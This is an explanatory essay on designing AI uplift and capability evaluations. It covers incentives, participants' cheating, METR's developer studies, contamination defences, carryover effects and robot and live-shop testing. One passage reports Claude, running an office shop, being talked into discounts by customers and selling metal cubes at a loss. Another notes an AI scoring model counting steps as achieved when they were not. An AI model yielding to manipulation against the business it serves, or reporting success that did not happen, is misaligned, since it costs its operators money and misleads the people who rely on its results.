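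Rewarding speed is safer when everyone has the same task and a program checks the result. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial that gave programmers an incentive to build a simple web server as quickly as possible. Nobody could split that job in two, and automatic tests would catch a server that didn't work. But few programmers spend their days building small servers from scratch, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary work.

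A completion bonus does little for recruitment but strongly discourages people from leaving near the end. Suppose participants earn $20 an hour and receive another $600 if they complete all 160 hours. At the start, the bonus is worth an extra $3.75 an hour. With 40 hours left it is worth $15 an hour, and with ten hours left, $60. An ethics board may object to this because someone who wants to quit in the last week would have to give up $600. Paying half of the bonus at the midpoint would halve that loss.

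Prizes can make participants try harder, as a determined attacker would, and they can be cheap. Active Site paid by the hour with a completion bonus. If it had also offered $1,000 for completing the core sequence, the prizes would have cost $9,000, because nine people succeeded. But to a participant with a 6% chance of winning, the prize would have been worth about $60 for 156 hours of work. Smaller prizes for each step would probably motivate more people.

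Prizes can also motivate the two arms unequally. If Active Site's participants had shared the forecasters' median expectations (12% success without AI and 27% with it), a $1,000 prize for success would have been worth an average of $120 to someone in the control arm and $270 to someone in the AI arm. The AI arm would have had more reason to work hard, and the evaluators would have mistaken the effect of that extra effort for the effect of AI. They could avoid this by giving each arm its own prizes, such as one for each of the arm's ten best results.

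### A larger prize is a larger reason to cheat

A prize also gives the control arm a reason to use AI secretly. For someone who cares only about money, cheating pays if:

Δ × P > q × L

Here P is the prize, Δ is how much the participant thinks AI would raise their chance of winning it, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the participant would lose if caught.

With the forecasters' figures, Δ is 15 percentage points, so secretly using AI is worth $150 if the prize is $1,000. If the evaluators catch one cheat in 20 and withhold $1,500 of pay, a cheat's expected loss is $75. To make cheating unprofitable, the evaluators would have to cut the prize below $500, catch more than one cheat in ten, or withhold more than $3,000.

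Most people don't calculate like this. Some would never cheat, and others would use AI without any prize, just to finish a dull task faster. But in the formula, the temptation depends on what participants believe about AI, so a system that doesn't help can still tempt people who expect it to. Giving each arm its own prizes increases the temptation, because a secret AI user in the control arm then competes only with people who don't have AI.

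Withholding pay has drawbacks too, because it punishes people who used AI by accident and discourages others from admitting they used it. Becker and colleagues dropped one developer's work because of widespread cheating but still paid the developer in full. Several practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that evaluators should reward compliance and not rely only on catching violators. For example, an evaluator could move part of the prize money into a bonus for every participant whose sessions pass a check.

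### METR's first developer study

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

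Because the coin toss applied to tasks, nearly every developer contributed results both with and without AI, so a few unusually fast developers couldn't easily distort the comparison. Becker and colleagues also used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε covers everything the forecast missed. Allowing AI multiplies the time by e^β. Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but judging by the forecasts, they happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

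The tasks took two hours on average and about 490 hours in total, which comes to roughly $74,000 in pay. Training, calls and interviews took fewer than five hours per developer and would have added at most $12,000.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. METR considers this gap between belief and measurement better supported than the slowdown itself. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, so a somewhat different set of tasks might have shown no effect, but a 20% saving is much further outside the interval.

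Developers mostly followed the rules. After Becker and colleagues removed the developer who cheated widely, they found AI use in 3 of 54 screen recordings of tasks where it wasn't allowed, and at least one case looked accidental. With so few recordings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. The team reviewed shorter recordings first, so they may have missed a higher rate on long tasks, where AI is more tempting. Still, far more cheating than this would be needed to turn a large benefit into a slowdown.

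Developers were also about equally likely to leave tasks unfinished with and without AI. They failed to complete six tasks with AI and seven without it, not counting 24 that they dropped deliberately, mostly because a task was too hard or no longer needed. But one developer said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

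### The second study

METR began a larger study in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the study's results.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | Over 800 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
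| Change in time with AI (95% interval) | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%). New: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) calculates a time saving of 6% for the whole second study. All three estimates for that study are small or uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect, though taken at face value they mean AI had gone from slowing developers down to helping them a little.

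By then, many developers were using AI coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

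METR thinks developers' rising expectations of AI were the main cause, and that the lower pay probably contributed. If the new tasks also took two hours on average, the pay cut let METR collect more than three times as many tasks as before for about the same money. At $50 an hour, 800 tasks would have cost about $80,000, compared with $240,000 at the old rate.

But the cut could easily have changed which tasks developers were willing to submit. If the coin toss rules out AI for the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, the developer works 18 extra hours. If the developer's time is worth $100 an hour, those hours leave them $900 worse off at a pay rate of $50 an hour and $900 better off at $150. The higher rate might have kept this task in the study, but METR would have had to pay $3,000 for the 20 hours of work without AI.

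As AI improves, the control arm, which works without it, may become the more expensive one. METR (2026) makes this point in its report on a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For someone earning $12,500 a month, that is about $3,600, or $23 for each hour of a 160-hour month. METR considers these answers weak evidence because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit, and because nobody had to give anything up. But if the figure is even roughly right, a study that takes AI away will have to pay participants noticeably more than one that doesn't.

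### How withheld tasks hide a speedup

An invented example shows how much withheld tasks can matter. A developer has 100 tasks. Sixty are routine and take 2 hours each without AI or 1.9 hours with it. The other 40 are well suited to AI and take 5 hours each without it or 1 hour with it.

| Tasks the developer submits | Total time without AI | Total time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 320 hours | 154 hours | 52% |
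| 60 routine, 10 suited to AI | 170 hours | 124 hours | 27% |
| 60 routine only | 120 hours | 114 hours | 5% |

AI would halve the developer's total working time, but the study could find a saving of only 5%. The coin toss doesn't prevent this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. A larger study wouldn't help either, because adding more tasks chosen the same way would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

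Developers who refuse to join have a similar effect if they are the ones who benefit most. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably lower than the true time saving. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. In the first study, they couldn't tell whether AI was helping them overall. A task that a developer refuses to do without AI might not go much faster with it.

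TFD's analysis gives METR's view some support. AI saved developers 12% of their time on tasks where they had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, so I would treat this as weak evidence. TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing tasks and developers by assuming that half of each had stayed out and that they resembled those with the largest savings. This raised the overall saving from 6% to 20%. The assumption is deliberately generous. In METR's survey, 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks, so the share of missing tasks could be much smaller.

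Developers could be asked to list the tasks they hold back and make the same kinds of forecasts for them as for the others. Researchers still wouldn't know the real times, but they could see how many tasks were missing and how much developers expected AI to help with them. Listing each task would take a few minutes, though developers might not keep the list complete.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Leaving unfinished tasks out of the average can reverse a result. Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours without AI and half take 10, so the average is 6 hours, and with AI the average is 3. If developers abandon all the 10-hour tasks when they can't use AI, the recorded average without AI falls to 2 hours, and AI appears to increase the average time by 50% when it actually halves it.

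Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited. If a developer finishes two tasks this way between nine and ten o'clock, recording an hour for each counts the same hour twice, and splitting the hour requires the developer to remember how much time they spent on each task. METR considered this problem less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but it will probably grow as more developers run several agents at once.

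Developers also reported that AI changed the quality of their work and which tasks they attempted. If someone uses the time AI saves to write better documentation, a study that measures only time will miss the benefit.

### What METR has done since

METR considered several new designs. It could run shorter, more intensive studies with higher pay, so that more people would follow the rules. It could give everyone the same task, so that developers could not withhold tasks. Or it could assign each developer to work with AI on every task or on none. This design would reduce the withholding of tasks, but more people would probably refuse to take part, because those in the control arm could not use AI at all. It would also need more developers, since each one would contribute to only one arm.

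In the meantime, METR turned to cheaper evidence, including the survey of technical workers and an analysis of its own staff's records of working with Claude Code, which METR (2026) treats as a rough upper limit on the time saved. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

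Nobody had to work without AI for this assessment, so refusals and withheld tasks weren't a problem. But without a control group, the 80% depends much more on the team's judgement. Outsiders can't check most of that judgement, because before publication Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR returned to random assignment in the two-model pilot mentioned earlier, which it published on November 30, 2026. Participants all had to speed up the same program for training an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. METR found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

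This design avoids many of the second study's problems. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. Parallel agents were also less of a problem, since METR fixed the working time and measured the result. Someone with Opus 4.6 might still have been tempted to use Fable 5 secretly, but probably less than someone with no AI. The pilot covers only one task, whose result is unusually easy to measure.

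### Keeping AI out of the control arm

To measure how much AI access adds, evaluators need a control arm without it. Patients in a drug trial's control arm usually can't get the drug, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, but anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. The interviewees distinguished contamination, in which people in the control arm use AI themselves, from spillover, in which they benefit from someone else's use of it, for example by copying a friend's AI-written plan.

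The interviewees suggested several defences. I assumed the costs below for a trial of 150 people, 75 per arm, who each work 20 hours and take part in three batches of 50. At $20 an hour, paying them comes to $60,000.

| Defence | Assumed cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied laptops (50 at $300, shared by the batches) | $15,000 | Participants' own phones |
| Blocked AI sites (40 hours of a technician's time at $60) | $2,400 | New AI sites, and AI inside permitted tools |
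| A second room and supervisor (60 hours at $130) | $7,800 | Conversations after the session |
| Review of the control arm's screen recordings at four times normal speed (375 hours at $25) | $9,400 | AI use on another device |
| Amnesty survey (10 minutes per person in the control arm) | $250 | People who don't admit it |

Together these cost about $35,000, more than half as much as the pay, though the laptops would be available for the next trial.

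**Supplied devices and blocked sites** work best together. A participant can get around a block on the building's network by using a phone's mobile connection, and can reach a chatbot from a supplied laptop if nothing on it is blocked. Active Site used both measures. Someone also has to keep the list of blocked sites up to date and decide whether to allow ordinary tools that include AI. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines in the tasks done without AI, even though some search engines use it. Blocking them all would have kept AI out of the control arm more fully, but made the tasks much less like normal work.

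These defences suit a supervised laboratory better than a study of everyday work. The developers in METR's study worked on their own projects over several weeks, using their own software set up the way they liked. A locked-down laptop would have slowed them down for reasons unrelated to AI.

Separate rooms mainly prevent spillover between the arms. An evaluator without a second room can schedule the arms at different times, which saves the rent but takes longer. Recruiting people who live far apart also works, as long as they don't need to share equipment. None of these measures stops people within an arm from helping each other. If everyone with AI sits in one room and exchanges useful prompts, the trial measures the combined effect of having AI and being in a room with other people who use it. Their results also become more alike, which reduces statistical power, just as assigning whole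 school classes to an arm does.

Monitoring can cost a little or a lot. Becker and colleagues paid people an hourly rate to label 143 hours of screen recordings, noting what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. They checked one submission in ten and gave a $250 bonus to people whose labels were accurate enough. If labelling took twice as long as the video and cost $25 an hour, the 143 hours would have cost about $7,150 to label. This was worthwhile because the labels also showed how developers spent their time.

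Catching cheats takes less detail, and an evaluator can save money by reviewing a random sample of sessions. If someone uses AI in one session out of five, checking four of their sessions gives about a 59% chance of catching them, and checking ten gives about 89%. People who know somebody may watch are also less likely to cheat, though they may work differently than they would alone.

Removing people who cheated from the analysis can bias the comparison. People in the control arm may be more likely to use AI if they are struggling. Removing them leaves a stronger control arm, while equally weak people remain in the AI arm, where AI use is allowed. METR could drop a developer more safely because this removed that developer's tasks both with and without AI. In a trial with separate groups of people, the main analysis should therefore include those who cheated, as Active Site's did, and a second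 analysis can show whether removing them changes the result.

In an **amnesty survey**, the evaluator asks participants after the trial whether they broke the rules and promises that they won't lose money for answering honestly. This is by far the cheapest defence, and it can reveal AI use at home, which recordings of the sessions would miss. The answers can also be used to estimate how much contamination has shrunk the result. If 10% of the control arm admit to using AI, and they got its full benefit, a measured difference of 9 percentage points suggests a true difference of about 10. That estimate is a lower limit if other people in the control arm used AI but didn't admit it.

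Evaluators should promise the amnesty only after participants have finished the work. If participants know from the start that the evaluator will forgive everything, q × L in the formula above is zero and any prize makes cheating worthwhile. Evaluators who recruit the same people repeatedly can't keep the amnesty a surprise for long.

I would start with site blocking, a random check of recordings and an amnesty survey, which together cost a few thousand dollars in this example. Laptops and separate rooms make more sense when the prize is large, the trial lasts for weeks or the participants already know each other.

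### Why participants know which arm they are in

In a drug trial, researchers can give the control arm a dummy pill so that patients don't know who got the real drug. This is called blinding, and it stops patients' expectations from creating a difference between the arms. Researchers can't hide from participants whether they are talking to an AI system.

These expectations can raise or lower effort in either group. People with AI might try harder because they think they can succeed, or check their work less because they trust the system. People without it might give up sooner, or work harder to prove they don't need it.

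METR's first study is a good example of expectations making people slower. Developers could ignore the AI whenever it didn't help, so allowing it should have barely slowed them if they had judged it correctly. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown. Some developers also said that being in an experiment led them to use AI more than was useful. But those who reported using it normally were slowed too, so being in an experiment probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown.

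Evaluators can still blind the people who score and analyse the results, as Active Site and Amazon did for scoring. They can also avoid telling participants their hypothesis. In a comparison of two AI models, they can hide the models' names, although experienced users may recognise a model from its style. Collecting forecasts before random assignment, as METR did, shows how strong the expectations are but doesn't remove them.

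How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Paskov and colleagues point out that expectations can either distort a study's results or be part of how people really use AI. If a company's staff would gain confidence from having an AI system, a study for that company should include that effect.

An estimate of how much AI helps attackers should include any encouragement they get from having a chatbot, since that may well happen outside the study too. The control arm's disappointment should be excluded, because real attackers without a chatbot haven't just seen one randomly assigned to other people. If disappointment lowers the control arm's success rate from 20% to 17%, and 25% succeed with AI, the measured benefit will be 8 percentage points when the real one is 5. Promising the control arm access to the AI system after the trial might reduce the disappointment and would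 cost very little.

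## Resetting people, laboratories and live systems between trials

An evaluator who has recruited, paid and supervised 40 people will want more than one result from each, but people can't unlearn a task between trials. Someone who has drafted one contract will usually draft the next one faster, with or without AI. This is carryover, an effect of an earlier trial that remains in the person or thing being tested. Carryover can also slow people down if the first trial left them tired or bored.

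### When learning looks like uplift

A crossover design, in which each person works once with AI and once without, may need only a quarter as many participants as a study with separate groups. However, what people learn from the first task affects how they do the second, and this can be mistaken for an effect of AI.

Suppose a contract takes 100 minutes to draft without AI. AI cuts the time by 10%, and having drafted a similar contract before cuts it by 20%.

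| Order | First contract | Second contract | What AI seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, then with it | 100 minutes | 72 minutes | Save 28% |
| With AI, then without it | 90 minutes | 80 minutes | Add 12.5% |

If everyone starts without AI, as Amazon's crossover group did, most of the apparent time saving comes from practice, and even a useless AI system would seem to save 20%. If everyone starts with AI instead, a useful system seems to slow people down.

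The usual remedy is to counterbalance the order, with a random half of the participants starting with AI and the other half without it. Practice then helps both conditions equally. The average is 81 minutes with AI and 90 without, which gives the correct saving of 10%.

Counterbalancing works only if people learn as much from doing the first task with AI as from doing it without. Someone who lets a chatbot write the whole contract may learn very little, while a person who studies the chatbot's draft may pick up a better method and keep using it after losing access. In the next table, AI still saves 10% and practice without AI saves 20%, but the benefit of practice with AI varies.

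| Time saved on the second contract by practising with AI | Average with AI | Average without AI | What AI seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81 minutes | 90 minutes | Save 10% |
| 5% | 81 minutes | 97.5 minutes | Save 17% |
| 40% | 81 minutes | 80 minutes | Add 1% |

In the last row, a chatbot that teaches people well appears worthless because the people who used it first perform so well without it afterwards. Adding participants wouldn't correct this.

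The evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing only the first contracts, since nobody had practised yet. But the study then becomes an ordinary trial with separate arms and only a quarter of the people it needs. It is better to decide before recruiting whether people are likely to learn different amounts with and without AI, and to use separate arms if they are.

Drug trials often include a gap between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. In AI evaluations, a gap helps tired participants recover, but they will still remember much of what they learned, and some may use the extra time to read about the task.

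The two contracts also have to differ, or people could copy their first answer. One contract will probably be harder than the other, so the evaluator can split 40 people into four groups of ten that cover both orders and both ways of pairing the contracts with AI. That way, the harder contract doesn't put either condition at a disadvantage.

Crossover designs work poorly with novices. A participant in Active Site's trial who learned to grow cells with AI in July would no longer have been a novice when trying it without AI in August.

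The AI system itself is much easier to reset. The evaluator usually just starts a new conversation. If the product keeps notes about its users between conversations, the evaluator also has to delete them, or advice from the first trial may reappear in the second.

### Waiting for bacteria

Laboratories avoid most carryover by replacing used materials, such as tubes, with fresh ones for each trial. This costs money. A new batch of cells may also behave differently from the last, so careful laboratories repeat a standard procedure with each new batch and compare their other results against it.

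Using fresh materials doesn't eliminate the wait for results. Bacteria spread on a plate typically need a night to grow into visible colonies. A second technician can halve the plate preparation time, but the colonies won't grow any faster. If each attempt at a task takes three days, a trial with 39 daily sessions allows at most 13 consecutive attempts, however many staff are on duty.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) shows how these waits shape an evaluation. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a common procedure for copying DNA. The procedure joins a gene to a ring of DNA and gets bacteria to take up the ring. Bacteria that take it up grow into colonies, so more colonies mean a better procedure.

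In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 ways of joining the DNA. Human scientists tested them, 44 in total, by counting the colonies and comparing the counts with those from the standard procedure. GPT-5 received the best results before making its next proposals. Nobody advised GPT-5 between rounds, apart from clarifying questions.

OpenAI chose this procedure partly because one experiment takes only one or two days, but five rounds still take at least five to ten days. The scientists could have tested all 44 versions at once if they had known them in advance, but then GPT-5 couldn't have learned from the results, and OpenAI wanted to measure that learning. Some proposals had to wait longer because they needed ingredients the laboratory didn't have.

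The scientists also tested 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, all in a single round. The best method gave 36 times as many colonies as the standard one, simply by spinning the bacteria down in a centrifuge and removing half the liquid before adding the DNA. The best way of joining the DNA, found over five rounds, gave 2.6 times as many. Together, the two changes gave a 79-fold improvement.

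To save work, the scientists measured each version only once in the first tests. When they retested the eight best ways of joining the DNA, many showed smaller effects, as usually happens when someone picks the best of many noisy results. If 44 versions were all exactly as good as the standard one, and each measurement had a typical error of 30%, the best would appear about 65% better by luck alone. Measuring every version three times would have required 132 reactions instead of 44, but hardly any more waiting.

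A lucky result did more harm here than in an ordinary comparison because it carried over into the next round. OpenAI thinks single outliers kept one family of unreliable reactions among the top results, so GPT-5 was learning partly from noise. The team retested the final winners in three independent experiments, which makes the 79-fold figure much more trustworthy than the early results.

OpenAI reports no comparison with biologists or another AI system given the same five rounds. The study therefore shows that GPT-5 could improve the procedure, but not that it did better than an experienced biologist would have in the same two weeks. Such a comparison would have doubled the laboratory work without lengthening the study, because both sets of bacteria could have grown at the same time.

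The partners also built a robot to do the laboratory work. It ran both the standard procedure and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The improvement raised the colony count 2.13-fold when the robot did the work and 2.39-fold when people did, but the robot's counts were about a tenth of people's overall. An evaluator who switched from people to a robot halfway through a study would have to rerun the standard procedure with the robot, or the drop in counts would look like a failure of the AI system. A robot can also work through the night, but each trial still has to wait for the bacteria to grow.

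### One robot trial, step by step

A trial in which an AI system controls a robot has four steps. If the task is to stand a moka pot on a burner, an operator first places the pot and the robot arm in their starting positions. The AI system then runs the robot until it finishes or time runs out. The operator checks whether the pot is upright on the burner, then puts everything back, which may mean retrieving the pot from under the table.

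Each robot trial is short, but running many of them takes a lot of human work. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of one robot-control system and its competitors that took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour. The paper introduces a system, also called AutoEval, that automates most of this work.

AutoEval scores a trial with a **success classifier**, an AI model that detects from a camera image whether, for example, the drawer is open. To train it, someone moves the robot by remote control and saves about 1,000 images of success and failure, which takes less than ten minutes.

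Next, a **reset policy** undoes the task. In robotics, a policy is a program that turns camera images into robot movements. The reset policy closes the drawer that the tested AI system has just opened, or takes the toy eggplant back out of the sink. A person teaches it with about 100 demonstrations, which take up to two hours.

The fault-detection software keeps the arm inside a safe area and restarts motors that fail after a collision. Another classifier checks whether the reset worked, and the software repeats the reset if it didn't. If repeated attempts fail, for example because an object has fallen off the table, the software messages a person on call.

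Zhou and colleagues ran AutoEval for 24 hours on two drawer tasks. It completed about 850 trials and needed human help three times. At an assumed one minute per intervention, that is three minutes of human work, over 99% less than the roughly 16 hours a person would need to run the same number of trials by hand. This comparison excludes time spent on call and the one to three hours of human work needed to set up each new task. Zhou and colleagues also allow for the robot being idle for about five hours while waiting for someone to respond.

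AutoEval's results agreed closely with those of human-run tests. Across six AI systems and five tasks, with 50 trials of each combination, the average correlation was 0.942, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But a high correlation can hide errors in the success rates. In one batch of 50 trials that Zhou and colleagues checked closely, AutoEval wrongly counted three as successes after failing to reset the scene, which raised the measured success rate by 6 percentage points. Such an error does little harm when comparing two robots if it affects both equally, but it matters to someone deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

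Carryover between trials also affects machines. When Zhou and colleagues tested one AI system repeatedly for 11 hours, its scores began to fall after about eight hours, apparently because the motors had overheated. If an evaluator had tested one AI system in the morning and another in the evening, the overheating could have made the second system look worse than it was. Zhou and colleagues now pause for 20 minutes every six hours.

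### Matching the scene instead of restoring it

AutoEval needs its own cameras, classifiers and demonstrations for every scene, so it makes many trials easier to run, but only in a few places. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) wanted results from many places, so they asked evaluators at seven universities to choose their own scenes and tasks. A central server sent each evaluator two AI systems without identifying them. The evaluator ran them one after the other from closely matched starting positions, scored them and said which was better.

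Having two AI systems attempt the same robot task in turn, in the same scene, is a crossover design. It works better for robots than for people because the second system learns nothing from the first system's attempt. The evaluator has to restore the scene only once per pair, between the two attempts, and can change everything before the next pair. Test sites therefore don't need matching scenes, so a kitchen in Montreal can differ from one in Texas.

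The evaluators made 612 paired comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five AI systems on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from the pairs, which used less than a third of those trials, matched the full ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. The check somewhat favours RoboArena because both rankings came from the same scenes. Atreya and colleagues concede that such varied scenes make it hard to study a single factor, such as camera angle.

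RoboArena still needs a person at every trial. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider students and volunteers too hard to rely on for such work, so they hired up to 30 full-time operators. In 41 days, the operators made 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, and ran up to 2,500 more trials on fixed tasks. If all 30 worked eight hours a day for the six weeks, that is about half an hour of staff time per trial, some of which presumably went to moving robots and recording demonstrations.

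Concentrating on pairs whose order is still uncertain saves some of this labour. Nguyen and colleagues found that this method reached about 90% agreement with the final ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs evenly took about 1,000.

Some trials could cause damage that nobody can undo. On the fixed tasks, operators stopped testing one AI system on a drawer after a single trial and another on a microwave after nine, for safety reasons. Nguyen and colleagues counted the missing trials as failures. This is reasonable for measuring whether the system can do the job, but a few dangerous attempts can then determine the whole score.

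### Resetting longer tasks

A trial that involves only a drawer leaves it open or shut, so one reset policy can return it to its starting position. Longer tasks can end in many more ways. If a robot has to open a drawer, put a lemon inside and close it, the lemon may end up on a plate, on the table or out of sight in the drawer, and the drawer may be open or closed.

*From Rollout to Reset* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) presents HALTER, a system that plans each reset based on how the trial ended. During the trial, HALTER takes an image every two seconds and records where the objects are, so its record still includes a lemon that has been shut in a drawer. A language model uses this record to combine simple skills, such as opening the drawer and putting the lemon back on the plate, into a plan. The robot carries out the plan, and the language model checks the result.

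Jiang and colleagues tested HALTER in 100 trials, 25 for each of four tasks. They compared it with a version of AutoEval they had adapted to longer tasks, and with a version of HALTER that used conventional motion planning instead of learned skills.

| Method | Scenes restored | Trials needing a person | Operator time | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset by hand | – | 100 | 88 minutes | 53 seconds |
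| Adapted AutoEval | 52% | 46 | 44 minutes | 104 seconds |
| Motion planning | 65% | 34 | 29 minutes | 137 seconds |
| HALTER | 76% | 25 | 24 minutes | 121 seconds |

HALTER cut operator time by 72%, but it was less than half as fast as a person. It needed help every four trials on average, or about every eight minutes at the reported pace, whereas AutoEval's drawer robot needed help about every eight hours. An operator could look after several robots running HALTER but couldn't leave them overnight, because most would stop after a few trials.

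The worst results came from a task in which the robot cooks a carrot in a stock pot. HALTER restored the scene in 48% of those trials, compared with 72% for motion planning, because its learned skills handled the pot less reliably. HALTER also misclassified the outcome of the reset in 9% of all trials. Mistaking a failed reset for a success is more harmful than the reverse, because the next trial then starts from the wrong position without anyone knowing.

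The main advantage of planning is that it can reuse skills. On three new tasks with the same objects, HALTER restored 75% of the scenes without further demonstrations, while the adapted AutoEval restored 1%. But an object that requires a new skill still requires demonstrations, 30 to 50 per skill in this study.

### Testing without resets

*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, November 2026), from the chip company NVIDIA, dropped the reset between trials. An AI model looks at the table as the last trial left it, invents a task that fits, such as putting the banana on the plate, and writes two to four yes-or-no questions for scoring. After the robot attempts the task, a second AI model watches the video and answers the questions, and then the first model invents another task. Low barriers keep the objects within the robot's reach.

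| | Trials per hour | Human work per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Manual resets and scoring | 14.8 | 4 hours |
| ScaleEvals | 23.0 | 5 minutes |

The ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with average progress in a manual test of 20 tasks, but the comparison covers only five AI systems, and one data point is in doubt. The comparison uses a manual average of 45% for one system, while the task-by-task scores give 41%. With 41%, the correlation falls to about 0.90, and a second pair of systems ranks in a different order in the ratings than in the manual test.

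The agreement is also in partial progress, not in finished tasks. One system completed 12.5% of its manual trials, which tied it for second place, but only 0.6% of its ScaleEvals trials, which put it last. These figures don't conflict, because the tasks differ, but a ScaleEvals success rate is a poor guide to how often a robot would succeed at a particular job.

The scoring model is lenient. Its grades matched those of human graders on 90.7% of the questions, but about a third of the steps it counted as achieved had not been achieved. Correcting this lowered every system's score without changing the ranking.

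A harder problem is that each AI system partly determines how difficult its own later tasks are. A clumsy system may push a cup into a corner, which makes the next task harder and lowers its score on that task as well. Collecting more trials doesn't remove this carryover. Sandhu and colleagues reduce it by comparing only tasks of similar type and difficulty and, in some sessions, by letting the systems take turns. They recommend using ScaleEvals for screening and then running controlled tests. That seems right, since screening takes only five minutes of human work and can identify which two of ten systems deserve a careful comparison.

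### Live systems that change because of the test

When an AI system acts on a live website or in a live market, other people respond, and the evaluator can't undo their responses between trials the way an operator can put a cup back in its place.

Suppose an evaluator asks two identical AI agents to buy five used bicycles each from the same online market. The first buys the five cheapest for $100 to $140, an average of $120. The second must choose from what is left and pays $150 to $190, an average of $170. It pays 42% more only because it went second. Reversing the order in another city would help, but sellers who have noticed the sudden demand may raise their prices in the meantime.

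Backups can restore a shop's own records, but they can't recall an email, recover money from a supplier or make customers forget a discount. These irreversible side effects also reach people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Evaluators can limit these effects by requiring a person to approve risky steps, but this takes staff time and makes the test less realistic.

Anthropic met these problems when it let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler, so Claude's emails to suppliers never reached real businesses.

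The shop Claude ran at Anthropic lost money, partly because customers' behavior changed during the test. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others started ordering metal cubes too. Claude bought a large number and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Employees also discovered that they could talk Claude into discounts. If Anthropic had then handed the shop to another AI system, that system would have started with customers who already wanted metal cubes and expected to negotiate prices.

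The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a shop that had mostly stopped making weekly losses. By then, Anthropic had twice switched to a newer model and had given the AI shopkeeper better records, a web browser and a procedure for checking prices. It had also added a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the two phases.

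The customers, who were Anthropic's employees, had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, and Anthropic lists this among the things that helped. The improvement is real, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the newer models. The effect of the AI manager is also unclear, because after it arrived discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

Anthropic wanted customers who weren't yet bored, so it let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both the shop's old and new setups. Recruiting new participants like this is the closest a shop can come to a reset.

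Running several shops at once would separate the model's effect from the effects of the other changes, but it takes many shops. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines, in the offices of several companies. Suppose four of them used a newer model and three an older one. Even if the model made no difference, each of the four would earn more than any of the three about once in 35 trials. In a simple comparison of rankings, only this outcome would be significant evidence for the newer model. Switching models every week in a single shop would give more data, but customers would remember the previous model's discounts.

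### A shop that can start again

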